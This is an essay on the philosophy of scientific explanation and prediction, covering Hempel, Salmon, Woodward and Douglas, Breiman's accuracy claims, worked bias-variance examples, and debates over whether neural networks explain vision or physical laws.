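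Hempel denied that untreated syphilis adequately explains why a patient developed paresis. Only people who buy a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, he observed, but buying a ticket doesn't explain why a man won first prize. The comparison works if we want to know why this patient developed paresis when most people with untreated syphilis do not, but less well if we want to know why he developed it and his brother, who never had syphilis, did not. Syphilis seems a good answer to the second question, even though people with untreated syphilis are still unlikely to develop paresis.

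Hempel illustrated his second reply with skin cancer. Strong ultraviolet light causes some skin cancers, but most people exposed to it don't develop the disease. Suppose some people are especially sensitive to radiation, and nobody has a test for this sensitivity. When an exposed person gets cancer, we infer that he was sensitive, and the exposure and the sensitivity together explain the cancer. We couldn't predict the cancer beforehand only because we didn't yet know he was sensitive. Hempel called such explanations "self-evidencing", because the event itself supplies essential evidence for one of the premises.

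This is a good answer to some of Scriven's other cases. We may learn only when a bridge collapses that metal fatigue had weakened it enough to bring it down. But an engineer who had somehow known this the day before could have predicted the collapse, which is all that the claim "explanations predict" requires.

For paresis, the reply assumes that some further condition separates the quarter of syphilis patients who develop it from the rest. There may be such a condition, but people accept syphilis as an explanation without knowing what the condition is. In physics there may be no further condition to find. Norwood Russell Hanson argued in 1959 that quantum mechanics explains single events that, according to the theory itself, cannot be predicted. Salmon concludes that no counterexample can refute the claim for deductive explanations, where it is true by definition, but that paresis is "quite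 telling" once the claim covers statistical explanations too. Most explanations drawn from medical or social data are statistical.

Scriven and Stephen Toulmin also appealed to evolution. Toulmin pointed out that no scientist had used Darwin's theory to predict the appearance of a new species, yet many competent scientists thought that it explained a great deal. Hempel replied by distinguishing the story of evolution from the theory of mutation and natural selection. The story reports that dinosaurs appeared and later died out, but it doesn't explain why. To explain the extinction, biologists would have to add detailed hypotheses about the dinosaurs' bodies, environment and competitors to the theory. Hempel argued that hypotheses specific enough to explain the extinction would also have been enough to predict it, at least with some probability. He thought that people overestimated how much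 of the story's detail the theory could explain.

Hempel keeps his position on evolution consistent by setting a high standard for explanation. Anyone who thinks natural selection partly explains an outcome without making it probable will reject that standard.

### Probabilities, causes and interventions

Another of Salmon's counterexamples suggests that the view went wrong by ignoring whether the facts cited are relevant to the outcome. A man takes his wife's birth-control pills for a year and does not become pregnant. No man who regularly takes the pills becomes pregnant, so we can deduce the outcome and predict it with certainty, but the pills had nothing to do with it. Syphilis, by contrast, is relevant to paresis even though a person with syphilis is unlikely to develop it.

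Salmon's statistical-relevance model therefore replaced high probability with a difference in probability. Roughly, a factor helps to explain an outcome if

P(outcome | factor and background) ≠ P(outcome | background)

A man's probability of pregnancy is 0 whether or not he takes birth control pills, so the pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant. The probability of paresis is about 0.25 with untreated syphilis and 0 without syphilis, so syphilis helps to explain paresis. Salmon wrote that high probability has no particular virtue on this account, and that "what matters is to get the objective probabilities right."

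Salmon's account still links explanation to prediction, but it requires correct probabilities rather than correct yes-or-no forecasts. Suppose a model gives every patient with untreated syphilis a 25 percent risk of paresis, and no further fact about the patients would change that figure. The model can't identify which patients will develop paresis, and if we use it for yes-or-no forecasts, it will miss every case. On Salmon's account, it still contains what we need to explain the cases that occur.

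Comparing probabilities also helps with the barometer case. A storm is more likely when the reading falls, but once we know the state of the atmosphere, the reading doesn't change the storm's probability. The flagpole case remains a problem because probabilistic relevance is symmetric. If a long shadow is more likely when the pole is tall, a tall pole is also more likely when the shadow is long.

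Páez's *Axe the X in XAI* summarizes Salmon's later account, which bases explanation on causes. A causal process can carry a mark from one place to another. For example, a scratch on a rolling ball travels with the ball, while a mark made on its shadow does not travel with the shadow. Two processes interact when they meet and change each other, as colliding particles do. To explain an event is to show how it fits into the network of these processes and interactions. People who know the network can often predict events, but on this account an explanation does not have to make prediction possible.

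In 1978 Salmon asked whether a being that knew every fact and could predict everything would have any use for explanations. He answered that explanations would still add knowledge of the mechanisms that produce events. But in 1989 he wrote that such a being "would have no occasion to ask 'Why?'" The physicist David Deutsch uses an imaginary oracle to raise a question close to Salmon's.

James Woodward's 2003 account brings prediction back in another form. On his view, an explanation shows how the outcome would have been different if someone had intervened on its causes. An intervention changes one thing without separately disturbing anything else that affects the outcome. If someone saws 2 metres off the flagpole, the shadow shrinks from 17.3 to about 13.9 metres, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its far end does not change the pole's height. Similarly, pushing down a barometer's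 needle does not cause a storm.

Improbable events can still be explained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* sketches a condition in Woodward's style for a case where someone exposes a cat to a radioactive source that might or might not kill it, and the cat dies. The source explains the death if the cat was exposed and died, if it would not have died without the source, and if introducing the source on other occasions would also carry some chance of death. Untreated syphilis explains paresis under the same condition.

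Woodward's account requires correct answers about what *would* happen if someone changed something. Accuracy on ordinary test data usually doesn't measure this. The barometer predicts well on such data but fails once someone moves the needle by hand. The pneumonia doctors needed to know what would happen if they sent a patient home. If Woodward is right, the accuracy claim is too broad when it demands good forecasts of individual outcomes, but a narrower version holds, which is that an explanation of the world must be right about what difference its causes make.

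### Explanations as a source of new predictions

In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), Douglas argues that philosophers overreacted to the failure of the symmetry thesis. In 1948, Hempel and Oppenheim wrote that explanation owes its importance to its "potential predictive force", which lets people anticipate new events and partly control their surroundings. When Hempel reprinted the article in 1965, he left out the paragraph that made this claim. For the next forty years, Douglas says, philosophers developed theories of explanation with little reference to prediction.

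She does not want to revive the symmetry thesis, which she considers too strict because it requires an explanation to predict the very event it explains. In her view, an explanation needs to help people make *further* predictions that they can test. They need not deduce these predictions from the explanation. They may also think through how a mechanism would behave in slightly different conditions, or reason by analogy.

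One of Hempel's examples is about gunners, who knew from experience that a cannon shoots farthest when raised to 45 degrees. Galileo deduced this from his laws of motion. He then deduced that shots fired at equal angles above and below 45 degrees, such as 50 and 40, travel the same distance, which he believed nobody had observed. The gunners could already predict the best angle, but Galileo's explanation added a new prediction that people could use to test his laws.

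Douglas argues that people need explanations because they can't keep track of all the facts. Explanations organize the facts well enough for people to work out what to expect, while a being that could predict everything might not need them. The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct, since overconfidence and hindsight can also produce it, but new predictions provide a check. Breiman holds that an accurate model comes first and the explanation follows, whereas Douglas describes a cycle in which an explanation suggests predictions, and people keep, refine or drop the explanation depending on whether the predictions succeed.

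Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, use the history of scurvy to show the value of explanation. In the eighteenth century the naval surgeon James Lind showed by experiment that lemons worked against scurvy, and the British navy later gave its sailors a daily ration. For more than a century the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. People had been boiling the juice, storing it in copper or replacing the lemons with West Indian limes. Once chemists identified vitamin C as the active substance in the 1930s, these failures made sense, and manufacturers could produce the vitamin cheaply. The rule "lemons prevent scurvy" had predicted well under the conditions in which Lind tested it, but people needed an explanation to work out when it would fail.

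Douglas also answers Scriven about evolution. Biologists may be unable to predict the next new species, but they can predict which fossils should turn up in rocks of a given age, that no human fossils will lie alongside *Tyrannosaurus*, and how similar the genes of various species should be. She counts these as predictions, even when they concern animals that died long ago, because the people making them don't yet know the result. Rudyard Kipling's tale of how the leopard got its spots leads to no successful predictions about other animals, so she doesn't regard it as a scientific explanation.

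Cleland, in *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science*, gives reason to doubt that prediction matters this much in every field. She finds that scientists who study particular past events often accept hypotheses that have made no successful predictions, and rarely reject one because a prediction failed. Their predictions are typically too vague for success or failure to be strong evidence about a hypothesis. Douglas could reply that her own account describes how scientists *should* judge explanations. But if Cleland is right about how these scientists work, Douglas must either accept that vague predictions are enough or conclude that much respected work in these fields fails to meet her standard.

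### Whether these accounts apply to neural networks

Philosophers developed these accounts to explain things like planets, diseases and pendulums. In 2021 Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argued that four of them apply equally well to neural networks: Hempel's deductive and statistical models, Salmon's account of causal processes, and a related account based on mechanisms. Their main premise is that complexity doesn't make anything unexplainable. If we replace one law in a deduction with a thousand laws that jointly imply it, the explanation becomes harder to understand, but the conclusion still follows.

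A toy network shows how the deductive version works. It takes two numbers from an image, calculates 0.8x₁ − 0.5x₂, and outputs "cat" whenever the result is above 0.1. For an image with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.4, the result is 0.6, so the output "cat" follows. The formula serves as the laws, and the two input values are the particular facts. For a real network, Erasmus and colleagues would list every weight, how the parts connect, the input values and the rule for choosing an answer. The list might contain millions of numbers, but it would have the same form.

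Páez rejects the whole project. His best argument against the deductive version is that a list of weights is not a law. Hempel insisted that a law must be general and can't just summarize a finite number of particular facts. Páez argues that a trained network is a device custom-made for one purpose, and that a description of it only summarizes such facts.

This isn't decisive, because a statement such as "any network with these weights gives output *y* for input *x*" covers inputs that nobody has tried and supports claims about what the output would have been if the input had been different. Hempel regarded both features as marks of a law. Páez himself writes earlier in the chapter that a model is "akin to a law of nature" because it can produce endless input-output pairs.

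Páez also argues that nobody can check whether such an explanation is true, because we have no direct access to a network's hidden layers and many different settings of the weights would predict about equally well. This argument is weaker. The training data don't determine a single set of weights, but anyone who has the finished network can read its actual weights and repeat the calculation. Outsiders who can only send questions to a company's model can't do this.

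Páez is more persuasive about the other accounts. A statistical explanation, such as that a reliable cat detector usually recognizes cats, doesn't tell us how it recognized a particular cat. Salmon's causal processes carry physical marks, but a network's "signals" are numbers in a calculation. The computer's circuits contain physical processes, but Páez sees no way to match them to the steps of the calculation. He wonders why Erasmus and colleagues didn't turn to Woodward's account, which needs no physical marks. They avoided such accounts because they thought them too dependent on the interests of the person asking. Yet networks suit Woodward's approach unusually well, since a researcher can change one input, leave everything else alone and run the network again.

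Even if Erasmus and colleagues are right about the deductive version, their explanation would satisfy few people who ask why a network gave a particular answer. Anyone who did the full calculation could predict the output exactly, as "explanations predict" requires, without learning which features of the image mattered. Páez proposes that researchers stop arguing over the word "explanation" and aim for *understanding*, which people show by using a system successfully, such as by predicting what it would do in other circumstances. This leads towards the simulation claim, which makes predicting the model a test of every explanation of it.

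Boge and Mosig take a middle position. They think that methods for explaining AI can help scientists explain the world as well as the model, but only as part of wider research, and only if scientists can test the resulting explanations. They cite Douglas for the testing condition. In one of their examples, particle physicists trained networks to separate interesting events from background noise. Adding quantities calculated from known physical laws to the training data hardly improved the networks, but performance collapsed when the physicists removed the information about those quantities from the data. This was good evidence that the networks had already been extracting that information, although it did not show how.

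## The case that explanation is a separate aim

Scientists can predict what will happen without knowing why, as sailors once did with the tides. Some writers hold that better predictions would never tell us why, and that explaining the world is therefore a different aim from predicting it. A few add that the aims can conflict, so that the more accurate of two models can be the worse explanation.

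### An oracle for spaceships

David Deutsch argues that even perfect prediction "is simply no substitute for explanation." He imagines an oracle that correctly predicts the result of any experiment but gives no reasons. Engineers could give it the design of a spaceship and the plan of a test flight, and learn how the ship would perform. But the oracle couldn't design the ship for them. If it predicted an explosion on take-off, it couldn't tell them how to prevent it. To do that, they would first have to understand how the ship was supposed to work.

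An obvious reply is that the engineers don't need to know why the final design is safe. They can change a valve, submit the new design, and repeat the process until the oracle predicts a safe flight.

Whether this works depends on how they search. If a ship has 100 parts and each part comes in two versions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible designs, and asking about all of them would take some 40 trillion years at a billion questions a second. Changing one part at a time takes only 100 questions and finds the fault if a single part is faulty. But if two parts are faulty and either one is enough to destroy the ship, replacing one of them doesn't change the forecast, so the engineers must try pairs, of which there are 4,950. They could narrow the search by asking for details, such as the pressure in a certain fuel line just before the explosion, but they would only think of that question if they already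 had some idea of what might go wrong.

The reply is still a good one, because asking about a ship with one part changed is asking about an intervention in Woodward's sense. If the ship explodes with the old valve and flies with the new one, and nothing else differs, the engineers have learned that the valve makes the difference, which is part of an explanation. So engineers who question the oracle carefully will collect explanations, even though the oracle only gives predictions.

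They still wouldn't know why the valve matters, so they couldn't tell whether the new valve would also save a ship with a different engine, and they would have to ask the oracle about every ship. The search also wouldn't find a design that nobody thought to submit, such as one that needs no valve.

Real engineers are worse off than engineers with an oracle would be. A model trained on records of past flights may predict similar flights very well but be wrong about the redesigned ship, which is the one they care about.

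### Cox's objection

D. R. Cox raised this problem in his 2001 reply to Breiman. He admitted, though it went "somewhat against the grain", that a black box is sometimes the better choice. He thought short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting were probably examples. In these cases the near future usually resembles the recent past, and forecasters soon find out when they need to recalibrate.

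His objection was about predictions for new conditions, such as the future course of the vCJD epidemic in the United Kingdom or how cutting medical X-ray use by 10 percent would affect cancer in the United States.

vCJD is a fatal brain disease that people caught from infected beef, and it takes years to appear. When Cox wrote, doctors had known about it for only a few years. A small number of early cases could mean a small epidemic of a disease that appears quickly, or the start of a large epidemic of one that appears slowly. A curve fitted to the yearly counts can't tell these apart. Forecasters also need to know how many people ate infected meat and how long the disease takes to develop, and they have to get this information elsewhere.

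In the X-ray example, hospital records would probably show more cancer among patients who had many X-rays, partly because doctors order X-rays when they suspect cancer. A black box could use this pattern to predict quite accurately who has cancer, but its predictions would not show what happens if doctors order fewer X-rays. That depends on how many cancers the radiation causes. If it causes 1 percent of them, and the number rises in proportion to the dose, a 10 percent cut in X-rays would eventually prevent 0.1 percent of all cancers. Both assumptions are about how radiation harms people, and the black box could be highly accurate whether or not they are true.

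Cox wrote that such predictions become "more and more tentative" without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman quoted the passage in his rejoinder and answered, "I agree." He accepted that when data are scarce and a policy decision can't wait, people should build a model from the available data, common sense and knowledge of the subject. But he objected that Cox seemed to limit black boxes to short-term forecasting and had picked examples "among the less interesting" of their successes.

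If Cox is right, the priority claim has the order wrong for many problems, because people need at least a rough explanation before they can predict. One such problem is predicting outcomes for pneumonia patients whom doctors might send home. Andrews extends the point to machine learning in general, arguing that it must rely on concepts or theory before it can infer anything from data.

Cox still linked explanation to prediction, since he thought the best test of a theory was whether it predicted well in new contexts. He was unsure about rational action theory, which treats political behaviour as people rationally pursuing their goals. He thought the theory explained the past excellently but had failed to predict real politics, and he said only that one couldn't dismiss it as totally useless.

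Having a theory doesn't guarantee better predictions under new conditions either. Northcott (2017), in *When are purely predictive models best?*, argues that explanation requires empirical success, and that in many social and field sciences only purely predictive models achieve it. In those fields, there is little reason to trust a theory-based model under new conditions if it has failed under the old ones.

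Weather forecasting has moved in Breiman's direction since 2001. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, describes neural networks trained on past weather with almost no scientific knowledge of the atmosphere. By 2021 such networks were only slightly less accurate than a leading European physics-based model, and later ones outperformed traditional models. But next week's weather usually resembles weather in the records, so these forecasts are closer to Cox's flood example than to his epidemic example.

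### When the false model predicts better

Cox's examples depend on changed conditions. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, shows that the aims can conflict even when conditions stay the same. She defines explanatory modelling as using a statistical model to test a causal theory, and predictive modelling as using one to predict new cases. Researchers often confuse the two. Of 1,072 papers in two leading information-systems journals, 52 made claims about prediction, but only seven built or tested a predictive model properly.

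The conflict comes from the way prediction error divides into parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the error that would remain even if we knew the true relationship exactly. Bias is error from giving the model the wrong form, for example by omitting a variable that matters. Variance is error from estimating the model's numbers on a limited sample, since another sample would have given different numbers. A researcher who wants to represent the causes correctly tries to keep bias low, while one who wants to predict tries to keep total error low and will accept some bias if it reduces variance by more.

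A small example shows when the false model wins. Suppose outcomes really arise as

y = βx₁ + 0.1x₂ + noise

where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, each has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. An analyst with *n* cases has to decide whether to include x₂.

1. If the analyst leaves x₂ out, every prediction misses the amount 0.1x₂. The average square of this miss is 0.1² × 1 = 0.01, however large the sample.
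2. If the analyst includes x₂, its effect has to be estimated. The estimate *b* varies around 0.1 from sample to sample, with a variance of about 1/n. Each prediction is then off by (b − 0.1)x₂, and the average square of this is 1/n × 1 = 1/n.
3. Estimating the effect of x₁ costs about the same either way. So leaving out x₂ gives better predictions when 1/n is greater than 0.01, which means when there are fewer than about 100 cases.

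| Cases | Added error without x₂ | Added error with x₂ | Chance that the estimated effect has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 16% |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 2% |

When the data are noisier, the false model keeps its advantage in larger samples. If the noise variance is 4, the threshold rises to 400 cases. Correlation between the variables also raises the threshold, because x₁ can then stand in for x₂. If their correlation is *r*, the threshold is 100/(1 − r²), or about 526 cases when *r* is 0.9.

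So the model that predicts best need not have the truest form. This damages Breiman's position less than one might expect, because the false model predicts better by being numerically closer to the truth. With 25 cases, an analyst who includes x₂ typically gets its effect wrong by about 0.2, while one who leaves it out treats that effect as zero and is wrong by only 0.1. The false model misleads people only if they conclude that x₂ has no effect at all. That could be serious if x₂ were exposure to a chemical and the question was whether the chemical does any harm.

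Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate dimensions and asks researchers to report both, even when their goal is explanation. A black box can also serve as a benchmark for a theory. If the theory predicts an outcome nearly as well as the best black box, there may be little left to discover about that outcome with the available measurements, but a large gap suggests that the theory is missing something.

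### The prediction-explanation fallacy

In *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) urged psychologists to focus more on prediction, although they acknowledged that the model closest to the data-generating process won't generally predict best. In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice (2024) worries that researchers who take this advice will start with a predictive question and then drift into explanation. They commit the fallacy when they use a model built for prediction as an explanation without considering the tradeoffs made to improve its predictions.

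Many such models leave out small effects. The lasso, a popular kind of regression, penalizes large effects when it fits a model. If the variables are uncorrelated, this shrinks every estimated effect toward zero by a fixed amount and sets any effect smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.15, an estimate of 0.1 for x₂ becomes zero. This often improves predictions even when many variables really have small effects.

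One of Del Giudice's examples is a 2019 study by Luo and colleagues, who trained a program to tell male from female brains by the shape of the cortex. The program was right 97 percent of the time. The researchers mapped the regions it relied on most and presented them as the main differences between male and female brains. The map showed only scattered regions, but the method assumed that few features matter, so it might well have produced such a map even if small differences ran through the whole cortex. Other studies also give reason for caution, because they show that programs of this kind are typically right more than 90 percent of the time, but only 60 to 70 percent once researchers adjust for total brain volume.

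People can also make the opposite mistake and treat differences between models as evidence that there is no stable pattern. Several groups have trained models to recognize a person's emotion from brain scans, and the models rely on different parts of the brain in different studies. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett took this as strong evidence for her theory that emotions have no fixed signatures in the brain. Del Giudice objects that the Rashomon effect can produce such differences even when the underlying pattern is stable. He adds that her theory may be right, but that this evidence does little to support it.

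The conflict eases with large samples, as in the table above, and when a model's built-in assumptions are true. It also changes in models with more adjustable numbers than training cases, which include many neural networks. Making these models larger can reduce variance again without adding bias. Del Giudice argues that such a network may represent the process quite accurately, but in a form too complicated to explain much to anyone.

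### Deep networks as models of vision

A deep network passes its input through many layers of simple connected units. Some neuroscientists use deep networks trained to recognize objects in photographs as models of how people and monkeys see. A platform called Brain-Score ranks the models by how well they predict the recorded responses of neurons, among other measures.

*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) challenges the common description of neural networks as the best models of biological vision. That description rests largely on the networks' success at classifying photographs and predicting people's errors and brain responses. Bowers and colleagues argue that a network could do all this while having little in common with biological vision, and that these networks account for almost no results from psychological research.

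The philosopher Deborah Mayo describes one of the experiments behind this criticism in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026). People and a network learn from labelled examples to sort objects whose category depends on how their parts are arranged, such as which part is on top. They agree until the experimenters swap the positions of the parts. People then usually put the object in a different category, but the network does not. It had apparently learned to recognize the parts, which was enough to predict the labels in training.

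Mayo's principle is that data support a claim only if the test could have shown the claim to be false. Agreement between a network and people on ordinary photographs is poor evidence that the network sees as people do, because many different mechanisms would produce the same agreement.

Jeffrey Bowers gives another example in a comment on Mayo's post. Centaur, a language model that simulates people in psychology experiments, predicted their behaviour better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. Bowers and colleagues gave it a memory test in which people can repeat about seven digits, and it could often repeat 256. It could also produce correct answers with a stated reaction time of one millisecond, or any other time the researchers requested. *Nature*, which had published the model, declined to publish the criticism. Its editor wrote that Centaur's creators had acknowledged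 that it was not a theory and that nobody should expect it to behave like people in extreme situations. Bowers replied that it is hardly extreme to expect a model of human memory to have a limited memory.

These results are good evidence that accuracy on familiar data can hide large differences in mechanism. They don't separate explanation from prediction, though, because the researchers found those differences through wrong predictions in altered conditions. Bowers and colleagues are in effect asking for a harder predictive test, in which experimenters change one thing deliberately. The Transmitter's *Trading places* connects this with the idea that a causal explanation is a prediction that stays correct under interventions. The article adds that passing such tests may be necessary for a causal claim, but that passing them doesn't reveal the mechanism.

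Defenders of the networks reply that such failures may not last. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, point out that networks improve quickly and that today's limitations often disappear. They want models that both predict and explain, without sacrificing either. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, argue that scientists use networks to express many hypotheses. On this view, the failure of the network that ignored the arrangement of parts refutes one hypothesis about vision, and another network may express a better one. This is a fair defence of networks as a research tool, but it does not support claims already made that a particular network sees as people do.

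In their response to the commentaries, Bowers and colleagues report that nearly everyone expects deep networks to play an important part in modelling vision, but people still disagree about what models are for. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues trace much of the dispute to this disagreement. Someone who requires an accurate account of the brain's causal structure will reject networks that someone looking for insight into its general organization might accept. They recommend identifying which features of a network its users attribute to the brain, and then testing those attributions. For example, researchers often assume that successive layers correspond to successive visual areas. Sexton and Love tested this in 2022 by replacing the activity of a network's layers with brain activity. Even activity from early visual areas supported the network's performance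 only when they matched it to a late layer, which is evidence against the correspondence.

### The comparison with Ptolemy

In the second century, Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre of the universe. In his system, each planet moves around a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger circle. Astronomers used this system to predict the positions of planets for more than a thousand years. Shmueli cites it as a false explanation that remained useful for prediction, since navigators relied on it until recently. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* compares Ptolemy's system to deep networks that predict the activity of neurons without revealing what the neurons compute.

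A simplified case shows how a false account can predict perfectly. Suppose that Earth and Mars both move steadily in circles around the Sun. Then the position of Mars as seen from Earth is

(Sun to Mars) − (Sun to Earth)

Each term is an arrow that turns in a circle, and the second still does so when we reverse it. Adding the two gives an epicycle, a small circle the size of Earth's orbit whose centre moves around a large circle the size of Mars's orbit. An astronomer who puts the Earth at the centre can therefore place Mars in the same direction every night as one who puts the Sun there. We could not tell which of them is right from any record of where Mars appears in the sky, however long.

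Predictions helped to defeat Ptolemy's system, although The Transmitter says they hardly improved when Newton's theory replaced it. Kepler's tables of 1627, which used ellipses, were much more accurate than earlier ones. Some of the most important predictions concerned something other than the positions of planets. Galileo, for example, had already seen through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases like the Moon's, which Ptolemy's arrangement did not allow.

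The same article reports a modern version of the problem. Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits using Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, to predict where the planets would go next, and it did so very accurately. Then they trained it further to output the force of gravity on a planet. The results were nonsense, and the law of gravity they implied changed with the sample of data. The network seems to have learned a patchwork of rules that worked for the orbits it was trained on, rather than the general law that physicists need to work out the path of a rocket to the Moon.

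### Whether a network contains an explanation

Boge (2021), in *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament*, argues that trained deep networks are only instruments, so they do not explain. On Beisbart's reading, the main reason is that a network's internal variables and weights represent nothing about what it predicts. A weight is just the strength of a connection between two units, whereas the numbers in a physics model of the atmosphere stand for quantities such as pressure and wind speed.

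Beisbart thinks this may be too strong. A network's internal numbers might turn out to track real causes, but scientists usually don't know whether they do. He considers a scientist who trains a network, uses it to predict an event, and sees the prediction come true. For the scientist to understand why the event happened, five conditions must hold:

- The network contains an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the event without irrelevant information and includes something like a law, a cause or a mechanism.
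- The explanation is true, or at least fits the central facts.
- The scientist accepts it.
- The scientist can reason with it, for example about what would have happened in slightly different circumstances.
- The scientist has good grounds for accepting it.

The first condition is hard to verify for a neural network. Suppose a network correctly predicts tomorrow's temperatures. One can write its calculation as a deduction of those temperatures, much like the one Erasmus and colleagues proposed, but nobody can tell from the deduction whether the network's function contains a law about the weather or only useful correlations. A traditional weather simulation is also too complicated to follow step by step, but its programmers built it from the equations of fluid motion, so they know it contains laws that also explain many other things.

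In 2023, Lemos and colleagues trained a neural network on the observed orbits of planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out" because Lemos's team, unlike Vafa's, had built Newton's second and third laws into the network and designed its connections to represent forces between pairs of bodies.

A network may also contain an explanation that is too complicated for anyone to reason with. Mazviita Chirimuuta therefore argues that neuroscience faces a trade-off between predictive accuracy and understanding. Even if researchers could write out all the equations in a trained network, she says, these would be far harder to grasp than older, less accurate models. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, accept that this may be true of individual models. But they reply that neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and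 that a model that is hard to understand can still teach them a lot about it if they analyse it and combine the results with other evidence. This is a good reply to the claim that greater accuracy *must* reduce understanding. It also means that the understanding comes from this further work and not from the accurate predictions alone.

Scientists can do some of this work without looking inside the model. Beisbart discusses a study in which Knüsel and Baumberger trained a random forest on monthly global temperatures and the factors that warm or cool the Earth. The forest reproduced the observed warming only when they included the human factors, which suggests that human activity is one cause of the warming. They changed an input and compared the answers, much as the engineers did with Deutsch's oracle, but they could not assume that the model's answers were true. The inference fails if the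 changed input is correlated with another cause that is missing from the data, and ruling this out requires considerable knowledge of the climate.

Vision may be a special case. Beisbart notes, following Boge, that people can also treat a deep network as a very simple model of brain tissue. The units and layers of a network that models vision might correspond to neurons and brain areas, and experiments such as Sexton and Love's can test whether they do. If they do, the network could explain something about seeing. A weather network can't explain a storm in this way, because it has no parts that resemble clouds or winds.

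## Whether more accurate models give truer explanations

Breiman held that when two models are trained on the same records, people can put more faith in what the one that makes fewer errors on new cases suggests about the data. A short calculation shows how far he was right. Several research groups have also tested the idea by experiment since 2020, and their results seem to conflict.

### What a low error guarantees

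For any given values of the inputs *x*, the outcomes *y* have an average, f(x), and individual cases scatter around it. If a finished model outputs g(x), its expected squared error on new cases is

E[(y − g(x))²] = E[(y − f(x))²] + E[(f(x) − g(x))²]

The first term on the right is noise, which no model with these inputs can remove. The second is the model's mean squared distance from f, the true average relationship. There is no third term because the scatter around f averages zero at every value of *x*. The bias and variance in Shmueli's formula are the two parts of this distance, averaged over the training samples an analyst might have drawn.

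Nobody knows the size of the noise in real data, so we can't tell from an error of 1.3 how far a model is from f. But if two models use the same inputs and are tested on the same kind of cases, noise adds the same amount to both errors. If one has an error of 1.3 and the other 1.1, the second is closer to f by exactly 0.2. This is the sound part of Breiman's argument. However, it shows only that the second model's outputs are closer to f on average, over cases like those in the test data, and explanations are often about other things, such as slopes or which variables matter.

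A model can have low accuracy and still support a good explanation. Suppose that

y = 0.2x + noise

where *x* and the noise both have variance 1. The variance of *y* is 0.04 + 1 = 1.04, and *x* accounts for 0.04 of it, or 3.8 percent. Even a perfect model leaves the other 96.2 percent unpredicted. Yet an analyst with 10,000 cases can estimate the slope with a standard error of about 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the estimate will fall within about 0.02 of the truth 95 percent of the time. If *x* were a drug dose that doctors had assigned at random, the analyst would know the drug's average effect quite precisely and still have little idea how any one patient would fare. The accuracy claim is therefore false if "predicts well" means predicting most of the variation. It can survive if the phrase means predicting about as well as these inputs allow.

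A model can also be highly accurate and get the slopes wrong. Imagine one that has learned the correct line plus a tiny ripple:

g(x) = 0.2x + d·sin(x/d²), with d = 0.01

The ripple never changes the output by more than 0.01, and it adds only 0.00005 to the squared error. But its slope, (1/d)·cos(x/d²), swings between −100 and 100, while the true slope is 0.2. A test set would need about 320,000 cases for the extra error to reach twice its standard error. A straight line fitted to 10,000 cases has, on average, twice as much extra error as the ripple, because the line's slope is slightly off. An analyst comparing the two by accuracy alone could easily choose the ripple.

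This model is contrived, but the slopes of useful models can be just as unlike the true ones. A decision tree's output changes only in steps, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the steps, even when the output closely follows a sloping curve. It is safer to ask how the output responds to larger changes in the input. If *x* rises by a whole unit, the rippled model's output rises by between 0.18 and 0.22.

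A less artificial case is the orbit-predicting network described earlier, from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), which predicted the orbits correctly but produced the wrong forces. A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), notes that this happened even with a network the size of GPT-2, an early large language model, and 20 billion units of training data.

Averages behave better than slopes. A partial dependence curve shows how a model's average output changes with one input. To draw it, an analyst gives everybody in the data the same value of x₁, leaves their other inputs alone, averages the outputs, and repeats this for other values of x₁. The square of an average gap can't exceed the average of the squared gaps, so if x₁ is independent of the other inputs,

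mean squared error of the curve ≤ mean squared distance between g and f

If the model's outputs are typically 0.1 away from f, the curve is typically no more than 0.1 away from the true curve. Explanations of this type are therefore usually at least as accurate as the model.

This no longer holds when the inputs depend on each other, because setting x₁ to the same value for every case creates combinations that rarely occur in the data. Suppose the outcome rises one-for-one with x₁, and x₂ has no effect but differs from x₁ by only about 0.01. The model 10x₁ − 9x₂ adds only 0.008 to the squared error, because the extra 9x₁ and the −9x₂ nearly cancel. But its partial dependence curves give x₁ ten times its real effect and make x₂ appear to lower the outcome sharply. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) prove a related result about describing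 the model itself. The sum of the partial dependence curves is the best summary of a model as a sum of separate effects when the inputs are independent, but not when they are dependent.

Even a model that matched f perfectly might not describe causes. For the pneumonia patients, f includes the lower death rate among people with asthma, so a perfect model would reproduce it.

### Equally good models that disagree

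Breiman named the Rashomon effect after a Japanese film in which witnesses to a death agree on the facts but tell very different stories about what happened. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best regression that uses five of them, out of about 140,000 possibilities. Breiman described three possible results whose errors are within 1 percent of each other. The first uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, the second uses 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, and the third uses 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only variable 8 appears more than once, and its coefficient is −0.6 in the first equation and −13.2 in the third.

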